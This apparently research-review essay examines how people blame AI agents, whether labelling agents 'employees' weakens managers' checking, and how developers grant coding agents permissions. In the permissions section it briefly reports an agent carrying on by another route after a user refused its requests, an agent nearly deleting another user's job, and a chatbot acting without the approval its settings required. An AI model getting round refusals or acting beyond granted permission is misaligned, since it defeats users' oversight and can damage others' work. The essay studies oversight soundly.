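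As Nass and Moon would have expected, staff at the invoice company might sincerely agree that Penny is only a tool and still be more lenient toward a manager who followed its recommendation. A policy requiring them to call the agent a tool would probably not change that.

The assistant also received 86 points more credit for an avoided crash than blame for a crash (d = 1.64). If managers judge agents the same way, they will overrate them and may give them more permissions than their records justify.

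### Names and apparent minds

Penny's name and friendly manner might also affect who gets the blame. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) began with five stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Each of 180 participants read three of the stories and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI tended to give it a larger share and the company a smaller one. The AI's share correlated at 0.36 with seeing it as able to plan and decide, and at 0.39 with seeing it as able to feel.

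Joo then directly varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. In one story an AI gave high-status people priority for Covid vaccines, and in another it censored important news. Some participants read about an unnamed system and others about "Tay", a tall man of 30 who hikes, has a dog and likes *Star Wars*. The 163 participants rated each party's fault separately on a seven-point scale. The AI's average fault rating was 3.03 with the personal details and 2.36 without them (p = 0.02). The other parties' ratings did not fall, and the programmer's and the company's rose slightly, though not significantly.

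In Joo's last experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and again divided 100% of the responsibility. When the AI was "Tony", a guitar player who could make intentional decisions, its share was 10%, compared with 6% for the unnamed version (d = 0.35). The company's share was 23%, compared with 29% for the unnamed version (d = −0.34). Both differences were significant in Joo's one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, but would not have been significant in the more common two-tailed tests.

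A humanlike description therefore probably increases blame for an AI, but from a very low starting point, and the evidence that it protects the company is shaky. It is also unclear how much a name contributes by itself, because Joo's participants read both the name Tony and a claim about the AI's decision-making. The results may not fully apply to a company that calls its agent Penny without claiming that it has judgement.

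### Delegation and punishment

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had people judge each other with real money, because a rating has no effect on the person being judged. In a German university laboratory, 149 participants each solved ten visual logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. For some, the delegate was another person in the room, and for others it was an algorithm with the same error rate as the people. The participant whose payment was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4, and set an amount for each possible outcome without knowing which had occurred.

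When the outcome was bad, people who had relied on their own answers received an average bonus of €0.85, and people who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30 (p = 0.041). Delegating to another person made almost no difference (€0.83, compared with €0.73 for relying on one's own answers). Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people, although the punishment here was only a smaller bonus, and delegating to the algorithm reduced it by about 44 cents.

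The statistics also leave some doubt, because finding a significant difference for the algorithm but not for the human delegate does not show that the two differences are unequal. Bonuses were also somewhat higher for successful delegation to the algorithm (€2.70 against €2.38), though not significantly, so participants may have approved of using it. Decision-makers didn't appear to exploit the leniency. Of those offered the algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% of those offered a person, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their choices depended mainly on how many puzzles they thought they had got wrong.

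The researchers gave the algorithm no name, voice or human appearance, to avoid encouraging participants to see it as human-like. A finance manager who hands the invoices to Penny might avoid more blame than these participants did, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Blaming Penny need not protect the people around it, because blame given to an agent doesn't always reduce the blame given to others. When participants in one of Joo's studies rated each party separately, blame for the AI rose and nobody else's fell. In two of Joo's other studies, participants divided 100% of the blame among the parties, so a larger share for the AI had to mean a smaller share for someone else.

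Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, also found that people can blame a machine more without blaming the humans less. They gave 145 people stories about accidents involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine", with the rest of the description unchanged. The robot label raised blame for the device by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but changed blame for the manager in charge of safety by only 0.03. In another experiment, 282 people read that a military robot had killed a civilian. They blamed the robot more when it was more sophisticated (3.53 against 2.95, d = 0.33), but its sophistication made little difference to how much they blamed the commanding officer or the robot's operator.

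In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, total blame increased when the story had more parties. When Henry asked for money and the AI chose hacking, their average blame ratings totaled about 123. When the story added a negligent developer, the total was about 187. The AI's rating did not change significantly, but Henry's fell from 50 to 36, although in this version he also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Henry's rating was 28 when the story described the AI as a language model and a separate tool, although he behaved as he had in the original version. A vendor's diagram of an agent's components might therefore make the agent's user look less blameworthy. These comparisons are less reliable than the others because Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups at different times, and the later participants were on average about eight years older.

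Other results also point to some trade-off. In the third study by Meier and colleagues, more blame for one actor meant less for the other, regardless of which was the machine. Participants in Longin and colleagues' research shifted some responsibility from the driver to the assistant. In Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser story, participants thought the company had acted less wrongly when it used a more sophisticated robot. They also blamed the company slightly less, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

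Blaming an AI sometimes reduces the blame placed on a human, but the total amount of blame is not fixed. The studies disagree partly because they measure blame differently. Some require participants to divide it, which guarantees a trade-off, while others use separate ratings, which allow participants to blame everyone. The human's role may also explain some of the disagreement. Blame did not fall for Dawtry and Callan's safety manager, whom the story described as directly responsible for preventing accidents, or for Henry when he had ordered the hacking himself. It did fall for Henry when his request had been innocent, even in the version where he left the AI unsupervised and the developer said that users were expected to watch it continuously.

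The safety manager's case suggests that a company could keep blame from shifting to its agent by naming a human owner and specifying her duties before anything goes wrong. But a duty may not be enough. Participants blamed Henry less even though he neglected his supervision, and they held Longin and colleagues' driver somewhat less responsible even though he clearly had a duty to watch the road. None of these experiments varied only the duty, so that is the obvious next test.

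Unlike blame, the £48,000 loss is a fixed sum, so dividing 100% is a reasonable model of a dispute over who should bear it, even though it is an artificial way to measure moral judgement. If people gave the invoice agent 10%, as Joo's participants gave Tony, the agent's share would be £4,800, but it has no money. Somebody else would have to pay that share, and the supplier, the company and the agent's provider would each prefer not to.

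### Stories without credentials

These stories contain very little about permissions. Carro and Lagnado's AI broke into a bank that had never given it access. The farming company did put Jarvis in charge of its fields, but participants did not learn whether it could have set a limit or required approval for a new fertiliser. No one in the stories resembles the administrator who let one account both change bank details and make payments to them. The nearest equivalent is the negligent developer, whom participants blamed more than the AI that did the hacking. This suggests that people will blame someone far from the harm if they know what she neglected. After a real incident, an investigator would first have to find out what was neglected, and the person who set the permissions might be reluctant to help.

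Participants also read facts that a company would have to establish for itself, such as that the robot knew about the pollution or that the AI had chosen the crime autonomously. The invoice company would have a log of actions, several employees with different recollections, and perhaps a written explanation from the agent that could be inaccurate. People who disagree about what happened may assign blame very differently from people who were all given the same account.

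Participants also lose nothing by giving everyone 80 out of 100. They don't have to dismiss a colleague or sue a supplier, and even in the laboratory, adjusting another person's earnings did not reduce their own. They are bystanders, unlike the managers in a later experiment who had to review an "AI employee's" work. Joo cites earlier research in which people blamed AI more readily when it served their own interests. The finance manager who approved the payment has a much stronger interest in blaming the AI than someone paid 75 pence to complete a survey.

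Much of the evidence also predates ChatGPT, which made conversational AI familiar to the public. Feier and colleagues ran their sessions in 2019, Stuart and Kneer published in 2021, and Joo collected data in early 2022. Their participants had to imagine a capable AI, and many probably imagined a robot. Greater familiarity could make people less inclined to treat AI as a social actor, as Heyselaar suggests happened with desktop computers. More capable systems could have the opposite effect, since Kneer and Stuart's participants blamed more sophisticated robots more. Carro and Lagnado's participants, who are among the most recent, did blame the AI heavily when it chose the crime, but people in 2019 would probably also have blamed an AI heavily for robbing a bank.

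## An experiment on managers reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked managers to check documents rather than judge a story. Every manager received the same flawed documents, but each was told that they had been drafted by an "AI employee", an AI tool or a human. On average, managers in the AI employee group did not differ detectably from those in the AI tool group in how well they checked the documents, how often they asked for a second reviewer, or whom they held accountable. The findings that made headlines come from the minority of managers whose companies already put AI agents on their organisation charts.

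Wiles works at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at a research institute run by BCG, a consulting firm. Their detailed tables are in a draft from March 2026. A July version changes the subtitle from "Evidence on Oversight and Accountability" to "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives figures from the July version, and the main ones match those in the draft.

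### Agents on the organisation chart

The draft describes an imaginary AI employee that closely resembles Penny. A company names its accounts-payable agent "Heath Ledger" and gives it a job description and monthly performance reviews. Unlike Penny, Heath Ledger can't release a payment until a human manager signs off. Real companies do similar things. A senior executive at a logistics company told the researchers that its agent, which they call Orion, was "technically an equivalent peer on your team" and had targets to meet.

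To find out how common this is, Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers at private companies in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or work charts. The draft dates the survey to January 2025, evidently a misprint, since *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's entry in a public trial registry, puts the fieldwork in January 2026.

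The 23% is a share of managers, not companies, so large companies count for more because they employ more managers. They also list agents more often. Of the managers with agents on their charts, 31% worked at companies with over 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of the managers without. The managers surveyed may also have been unusually keen on AI, since about four in five used a language model at least weekly. On the other hand, the figure is already old and may now be too low. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that the integration of agents into workflows has more than doubled since 2025, although a company can use an agent in a workflow without listing it on a chart.

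It is also unclear what being on a chart involves. The question covered "org and/or work charts", so software shown in a workflow diagram counted the same as an agent listed among the staff. Managers at companies that list agents were more likely than others to say that their company presents AI as a teammate (51%, compared with 24%), but also as a tool (76%, compared with 56%), so many companies evidently do both.

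### Three descriptions of the same documents

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Each manager read one of three introductions, assigned at random:

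- **AI tool:** you drafted these documents with an AI tool that you recently started using.
- **AI employee:** "ALEX-3", an AI system that joined your team six months ago as a direct report and appears on your department's organisation chart, drafted them.
- **Human employee:** "Alex", who joined your team six months ago as a direct report and appears on the same chart, drafted them.

The AI descriptions differ in more than the word "employee". The manager has only just started using the tool but has supervised ALEX-3 for half a year. She also used the tool to produce the drafts herself, whereas ALEX-3 produced its own. A manager might check a familiar assistant less closely than a new one, regardless of what it is called. The experiment therefore tests several features that usually come with AI-employee framing all at once, and can't show which of them matters.

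The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the errors that the manager caught. Precision is the share of her flags that pointed to real errors. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which are real errors. Her precision is 0.70, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 is 0.47. She can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, which would make her precision very low, or by flagging only the one error she is sure of, which would make her recall very low.

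The managers then decided whether to ask for another reviewer. When they had nothing to lose by asking, nearly all of them did, so the researchers also offered a version in which managers could gain or lose tickets, the experiment's reward. A manager who asked for a review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. If she didn't ask, she kept the tickets she had. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among herself, her team, the AI system, her organisation's leaders and anyone else.

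### No detectable effect on average

Across all managers, F1 was 0.003 lower for the AI employee than for the tool, against an average of 0.48. The standard error was 0.019, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03. This is fairly good evidence that the label has no large effect on the average manager's checking. The estimate for escalation is less precise. Managers asked for the second review with stakes 2 percentage points more often when they read about the AI employee, but the true difference could plausibly be as high as 11 points or slightly negative. They also assigned about 3 more points of accountability to the AI when it was called an employee, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard.

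Some managers may have missed the description. When the researchers asked who had drafted the documents, about a quarter of the tool group and a tenth of the AI-employee group answered incorrectly. Keeping these managers in the analysis is the right choice, because excluding them could make the groups less comparable, but including them would tend to shrink any measured effect.

The managers' answers about authority are the most relevant to permissions. When asked how their organisation should use an assistant like the one in the experiment, 43% of the tool group recommended giving it at least partial authority to make decisions. The share was about 6 percentage points higher in the AI employee group, which could be due to chance, and 23 points higher in the human group. Calling the system an employee may have had a modest effect, but it did not make managers willing to give it nearly as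 much authority as they would give a person.

The label also didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) expects that treating agents more like employees will improve adoption, although he would also keep humans responsible for oversight. The experiment is a poor test of his view, because 89% of the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left little room for improvement. The label did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee (69%, compared with 58%).

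The managers missed most of the errors regardless of how the drafter was labeled. Those in the tool group caught 41% on average. The managers had limited time and were reviewing unfamiliar documents, so they might do better in their normal work. Still, a company that counts a manager's review as a safeguard should probably worry more about the errors managers miss than about what it calls the drafter.

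### Managers whose companies already list agents

Wiles and colleagues expected the label to matter mainly where it was credible. A manager who has never seen an agent on an organisation chart may dismiss "ALEX-3, your AI employee" as a gimmick, while one who works with such an agent may take it as a description of her job. They therefore separately analysed managers at companies that list agents on their organisation charts, and found much larger differences.

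The table gives the average for the tool group at companies that list agents, followed by the estimated changes when managers read about an employee instead.

| Outcome | AI tool, companies listing agents | Change for AI employee, same companies | Change for human employee, same companies | Change for AI employee, other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.052 | +0.015 |
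| Asked for second review, with stakes | 50% | +22 points | −14 points | −3 points |
| Accountability: the manager | 51 points | −9 | +6 | +1 |
| Accountability: the AI system | 19 points | +8 | −20 | +2 |

The fall in F1 is about 16% of the tool group's score. Recall fell by 0.071, from 0.37. If the documents contained 20 errors, managers would catch about seven when they thought a tool had written the documents and about six when they thought an AI employee had. Precision fell by a similar amount, so managers did not just become more selective about what they flagged. However, the drop in precision was not significantly different from the change at other companies.

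Managers who read about the AI employee still held themselves more accountable than anyone else. Their share fell from 51 points to about 42, while the AI's rose from 19 to about 27. The points came from a fixed total, as in the blame experiments that divided 100%, so giving more to the AI meant giving less to someone else.

### Whether the extra reviews were unnecessary

According to a summary on Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, treating AI as human increased "unnecessary escalation". In the March draft, however, most managers had caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for a second review was usually the right choice, and the rules of the task rewarded it.

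Wiles and colleagues recorded whether each manager's decision about asking for help matched her performance, meaning that she asked after doing badly or declined after doing well. At companies that list agents, decisions matched performance about 17 percentage points more often for the AI employee than for the tool (roughly 68% versus 51%). That could happen without the managers knowing they had done badly. If most of them missed most of the errors, any group that asked for help more often would have more matching decisions. The researchers also compared decisions with the managers' own assessments of their work and found no detectable improvement in how often the two matched.

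The experiment did not include a second reviewer, so we don't know whether the extra reviews make up for the weaker checking. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and managers request a second review as often as they did in the experiment, regardless of how many errors they missed. The tool group and the AI-employee group would then both end up with about 49% of errors caught, but the company would pay for 22 more second reviews per hundred managers in the AI-employee group. If the second reviewer also thinks of ALEX-3 as a colleague and catches only 30%, the total for the AI employee's documents falls to 45%. Presenting the AI as an employee may therefore waste labour, lower quality or do some of both.

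### ALEX-3 and Alex

At companies that list agents, managers checked the work of ALEX-3, the AI employee, less carefully than that of Alex, the human. Their F1 was about 0.49 for the human and 0.37 for the AI employee, with the tool in between. They also took more accountability for the human's documents than for the AI employee's. The researchers conclude that managers treat an AI employee as a hybrid, neither a tool nor a person.

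The formal test of this comparison is the earlier result written differently, so it can't count as independent confirmation. The researchers rerun their earlier analysis with the human employee as the reference group instead of the tool. Both versions assume that being at a company that lists agents affects the tool and human groups equally, so the key coefficients are identical (−0.084 for F1 and 0.251 for escalation).

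Having an AI agent on the chart shouldn't affect how carefully a manager checks a human's work. Yet, relative to the tool, F1 for the human was 0.052 higher at companies that list agents and 0.014 lower elsewhere, a gap of 0.066, compared with 0.084 for the AI employee. Working with agents may make managers more careful with human staff, but the simpler explanation is that a subgroup this small can produce gaps nearly as large as the AI employee's by chance.

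### How much the subgroup can show

If the 23% held among those who returned, about 190 of the 813 managers worked at companies that list agents, or a little over 60 for each description. F1 is based on even fewer, because 100 of the 813 did not submit their reviewed documents. When estimates from groups this small are significant, they tend to be too large, because a small estimate would not have reached significance.

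The key test is whether the label's effect differed between companies that list agents and those that don't. The difference is clear for escalation (25 points, p about 0.004) and significant at the usual 5% level for F1 (p about 0.03). For accountability it is significant only at the 10% level, with p about 0.06 for the manager's share and 0.08 for the AI's. The draft doesn't adjust for the number of outcomes and subgroups it tests. With even a modest correction, probably only the escalation result would remain significant.

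Bedard's registry entry shows that the researchers chose their outcomes in advance, but the analysis plan is not public, so the entry doesn't show whether they planned this subgroup. They did ask about charts before the experiment, so the descriptions could not have influenced those answers.

The researchers randomised the descriptions, so the comparison between ALEX-3 and the tool is fair among managers at companies that list agents on their charts. But companies chose whether to list agents, so the experiment can't show that the charts caused the difference from other companies. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could explain the difference. They tested these one at a time, and none reproduced the whole pattern, but part of it appeared at companies with up to 1,000 employees, where the AI-employee label raised the AI's share of accountability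 by 5.5 points. That result is more statistically secure than the one for charts.

They do not report a check for seniority, which seems a more plausible alternative explanation. At companies that list agents, 43% of the managers were in the most junior of the three management grades, compared with 30% at other companies. Junior managers may be more willing to pass a decision upwards and may have less say over which systems they supervise.

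### Reports that left out the subgroup

Some of the confusion about these results began with the researchers. According to BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026), managers found 18% fewer errors when reviewing the work of an "AI employee", and accountability shifted by 9 and 8 points. The summary doesn't mention charts. The 18% probably refers to recall, which fell by about 19% in the subgroup in the March draft, whereas the better-known 16% refers to F1.

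Journalists repeated the figures as if they applied to everyone. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reported that people caught 18% fewer errors and were 44% more likely to escalate. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) said the whole group that read about the AI employee checked the work less well. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* also misreported 23% of managers as 23% of firms. The 44% figure is easy to misread because it is a relative increase, from 50% to 72%.

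*We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the *New York Times*) correctly reports that the stated source of the work made little difference overall, but that managers with AI agents on their organization charts caught fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had done the work. The experiment doesn't show that calling software a colleague will make managers careless at a company that doesn't list agents. That could still happen after a year of listing them, since a fictional introduction may be too weak to show what a lasting practice would do.

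### Managers' own professional identity

The claim that AI employees damage human staff's sense of themselves is based on the survey rather than the experiment. Managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate or employee were more likely to say that the way their company talks about AI makes them unsure of their professional identity. They also reported less trust in how the company would use AI and more concern about their jobs. According to BCG's summary, the Wall Street Journal's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports a 13% difference for professional identity.

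These correlations don't establish that calling AI an employee makes managers anxious. Leaders who use the term may also be cutting staff, which would make managers anxious whatever the leaders called AI, and anxious managers may be quicker to notice the term. The same managers were also more optimistic about their work and more eager to adopt AI, so they weren't simply demoralised.

Kropp and colleagues list damage to professional identity and trust among the findings of their randomised experiment. Rogelberg presents a 7% rise in concern about being replaced and a 10% fall in trust as results of reading about an AI employee. But the draft reports no experimental effect on identity or trust. It does report a result for job insecurity, which was 21% for the tool and 0.7 points lower for the AI employee, a difference well within chance. Twenty minutes of imagining an AI colleague would be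 unlikely to change anyone's professional identity, so the result doesn't rule out harm from working with one for years.

### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues explain their findings with what they call an accountability wedge, a gap between the party that people feel is responsible and the parties who can face consequences. Labelling software an employee may make people feel that the software is more responsible, but people still face the consequences. One manager told the researchers that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, yet when it makes a mistake "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In another interview, which Krass recounts in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a manager said that staff ask why "Kevin", their agent, made a mistake.

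On this account, a manager checks a tool's output because she regards it as her own work, and checks an employee's work because she is responsible for her staff and they are accountable to her. Both reasons are weaker with an AI employee. She still has the formal right to approve its work, but puts less effort into finding out whether she should. In HCAMag's article, Wiles gives the example of a spreadsheet named Steve, whose owner eventually comes to believe that Steve made the mistake.

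The gap exists even without the "AI employee" label. At companies that list agents, managers who had read that the AI was a tool still gave it 19 of the 100 points. The label may have widened the gap, but a company that banned job titles for software would still have most of it.

Wiles has also speculated in The Star that managers might blame the technical team or the executives who wanted AI employees. The accountability scores do not support the idea that managers blame executives more. At companies that list agents, the leaders' share of accountability was about 3 points lower for the AI employee than for the tool. The technical team was not among the named options.

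A rival explanation is that managers checked less because they expected better work. A manager who already supervises a dependable agent could reasonably assume that ALEX-3, with six months on the team, makes fewer mistakes than a new tool. *Delegation and Verification under AI* shows with a mathematical model that even workers without psychological biases can rationally check less than their employer wants, if the employer's standards don't match the effort checking takes. But the escalation results count against trust as the whole explanation, because managers who thought ALEX-3's work was excellent would have had less reason to ask for another reviewer. Wiles interprets these results as managers deciding that the work was "already not my job". The managers might also have asked for help because they felt unsure how to supervise such a colleague.

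The researchers sensibly recommend giving every agent an accountable human owner and setting minimum standards for review, but they did not test this advice. They had already introduced ALEX-3 as the manager's direct report, yet managers at companies that list agents still checked less. Naming an owner may work only if that person also knows what they have to check and what happens if they don't.

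### A replication with real permissions

ALEX-3 had no credentials, so no money moved if a manager missed an error in its budget. We can't tell from this experiment whether managers would check much more carefully when an agent is about to pay £48,000 to a new bank account, whatever the agent's title, or less carefully because consent fatigue had set in.

A better test would use a working copy of a finance system, with an agent that can change supplier records and schedule payments. Researchers would randomly vary whether managers are told the agent is a tool or an employee, and separately vary its permissions, changing only one at a time. They could then plant a fraudulent invoice and record which managers phone the supplier to check it. To find out whether organisation charts matter, they would also need to randomise which departments list the agent on theirs.

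The experiment should record how managers grant and revoke the agent's permissions as well as what they recommend. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes measuring delegation by what people hand over, what they inspect and when they take back control. By these measures, a manager who gives an agent wide access but revokes it promptly after a suspicious payment may be overseeing it better than one who grants little access and never inspects the agent's work.

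The design could also distinguish between the explanations. If the wedge is the cause, telling a manager that she personally answers for the agent's payments should restore her checking, even if she still calls it an employee. If she is instead making a reasonable guess about the quality of the agent's work, showing every manager its true error rate should remove the label's effect.

Judging by the standard errors in the March draft, the experiment would need about 140 managers from companies that list agents for each description to detect a fall of 0.069 in F1. That is more than twice as many as Wiles and colleagues probably had. If the true effect is half as large, it would need about 560 per description. Cullen and Perez-Truglia's *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026), a field experiment already on the registry, will study consultants who build their own AI coworkers at a large firm, but its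 main treatment varies the credit they receive for building them, not the label or the agents' permissions.

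## Interviews and surveys of people who grant agents permissions

Software developers decide many times a day what an AI agent may do to a live system, because coding agents ask them for permission to edit files, run commands and connect to other services. The managers who checked ALEX-3's documents never had to make that decision. A developer may say yes because she thinks the agent has good judgement, or because she is tired, in a hurry, or unable to tell what the agent is asking for. The remedy depends on the reason. Reminding her that the agent is only software won't help much if her real problem is fatigue from clicking "allow" eighty times in an afternoon.

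### How a permission prompt works

A runtime permission prompt is a question that the software around an agent shows the user while the agent is working. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the model requests to delete a folder. The software checks the request against its rules, which allow some actions, block others and leave the rest to the user. If the rules leave this one to the developer, the software pauses the agent and shows her the command. She can allow it once, allow it and similar commands from then on, or refuse. If she refuses, the software informs the model, which may try to finish the job another way.

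Agents differ in how often they ask users for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer, itself a language model, over which they had little control.

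A prompt also didn't always appear when the settings implied that it would. When the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had treated their original request as permission. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date, but users who believe they approve everything their agent does could easily be wrong.

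### What developers say they allow

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. The shares total slightly more than 100%, evidently because some people chose more than one answer. One interviewee who reads every request called it exhausting. Another said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

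Respondents also said which requests they would be more or less willing to grant:

| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely if the access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| More likely if they trust the tool or vendor from experience or reputation | 57.0% |
| More likely if safeguards constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
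| Less likely to let the agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Less likely if the request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant root or sudo access | 56.1% |

Root is the account that can change anything on a Linux or Mac computer, and the sudo command runs other commands with root's permissions. An agent with root access could delete the operating system.

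Most of the popular answers are about the action and where it happens, and would apply equally to a script with no judgement. Trust was a much less common answer, and its 57.0% is hard to interpret because the option covered trust in the tool or its vendor, based on experience or reputation. Two interviewees said they grant more permissions as they gain experience with a particular agent or model. A third pointed to the vendor's reputation and its safeguards against dangerous operations, which is closer to trusting a lift because a good company built it. A person can have either kind of trust without believing that the agent would recognise a dangerous command and stop.

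When someone refuses to give an agent root access, that doesn't necessarily mean that they doubt its judgement either, because many companies refuse root access to employees whose judgement they think is excellent.

Self-report is a weak way to measure how carefully people review permissions. Fewer than half of respondents said they read the prompts carefully, but in a later question 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Self-report may be even worse at detecting anthropomorphism. If Nass and Moon are right that social responses to computers are a habit, a developer who defers to her agent as she would to a colleague won't say so in a survey, because she doesn't know she does it.

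Salerno and colleagues also used a convenience sample, recruiting unpaid participants through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels, so people with strong opinions about agents were probably more likely to take part. Just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Refusing root access is therefore common among people like these, but the rate among developers in general could be far from 56.1%.

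### AI as a junior colleague

Some developers describe their tools in human terms. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers and then watched 14 of them do a coding task with an AI agent. One engineer said he treated AI as "my colleague who is slightly a junior engineer", whom he trusted, but not completely. The researchers report that this view was common but don't count how many engineers shared it, and the other person they quote called AI, more vaguely, "an assistant, not a replacement". Engineers who thought of AI as a junior were more likely to describe reviewing its work carefully.

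None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent, even though they had just discussed it in an interview. (A later passage of the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out.) Only two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One was building a feature for updating user profiles and saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile by sending a different ID. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that had unsolved problems.

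This result is suggestive at best, because the study had only 14 participants and the task had no consequences. One engineer said he would not have accepted the same work in his real job. But someone who gives work to a junior colleague, and means what she says about juniors, would normally state the important requirements and later check that they were met.

Some engineers showed caution more clearly in how they set permissions. One had removed his agent's ability to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want. Another was alarmed to find during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer, and said he would stop it at any sign of a script he hadn't asked for. Removing write access is the better protection because it works even when the engineer isn't paying attention.

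Like junior colleagues, AI agents do well on narrow, clearly specified tasks, sometimes state mistakes with confidence, and need someone to read their work. The comparison also supports least privilege, since few companies let a new hire delete a production database.

It fails in other ways, and these matter more as the agent's access grows:

- **Learning.** A junior who deletes the wrong folder will probably be careful with folders for years. An agent can save a note about its mistake, but the note only helps if the software puts it in front of the model next time and it covers the new case. The vendor can also replace the model, so that a good record belongs partly to a system that no longer does the work.
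- **Consequences.** A junior who is nervous about losing her job tends to ask before doing something drastic, even when she has the access. She may ask too often, but that is a cheap fault. An agent has no job to lose.
- **Knowledge of the workplace.** A junior picks up which systems are live and whose work is whose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent looked for the closest matching name and tried to delete that job, which might have belonged to someone else.

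A refusal also restricts an agent less than it would a person. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. He thought it had found a way around him, and couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had meant to set. A junior employee told not to open a password file will normally understand that she shouldn't get the password some other way, but blocking an agent's command to open the file doesn't block other commands that could reveal the password.

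The comparison may be most misleading because agents are so good at programming. In people, technical skill and practical caution tend to grow together over a career. A supervisor who sees an agent write expert code may reasonably stop thinking of it as a junior and give it a senior engineer's access, even though it still can't tell whose compute job it is deleting.

### Sharing data that a task doesn't need

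*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 205 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant. They saw 20 requests, such as booking a trip, and decided whether the assistant should always share each item of data, share it this once, withhold it this once, or never share it. The researchers included data that the task did not need in five of the requests, and warned participants that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much.

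All but 3.0% of participants shared something unnecessary. Participants were more careful with sensitive data, choosing "always share" for 55.6% of items in entertainment and 22.2% in finance.

Participants appeared less willing to share data when the agent made mistakes. The proportion who never chose "always share" was 17.2% for the ordinary requests and 25.6% for those with unneeded data. But there were 15 ordinary requests and only five faulty ones, so participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" for the faulty ones, and some of the difference would have appeared even if nobody had noticed a mistake. The rise in the proportion who chose "never share" at least once, from 68% to about 79%, is more convincing because it happened despite the smaller number of chances. Some people clearly noticed the unneeded data. They were reacting to a suspicious request, though, and had not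 seen the agent cause any harm, so the result doesn't measure how much access people withdraw after an agent has let them down.

Before deciding about permissions, participants also identified the data they thought each task required. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly thought it wasn't. Wu and colleagues interpret the 78% as a sign that many users believe the agent even when it is wrong, but it could equally come from people misjudging for themselves what a travel site needs. The 38% is harder to explain by misjudgment, and might reflect deference to the agent, indifference about the data, or the fact that the situation was imaginary.

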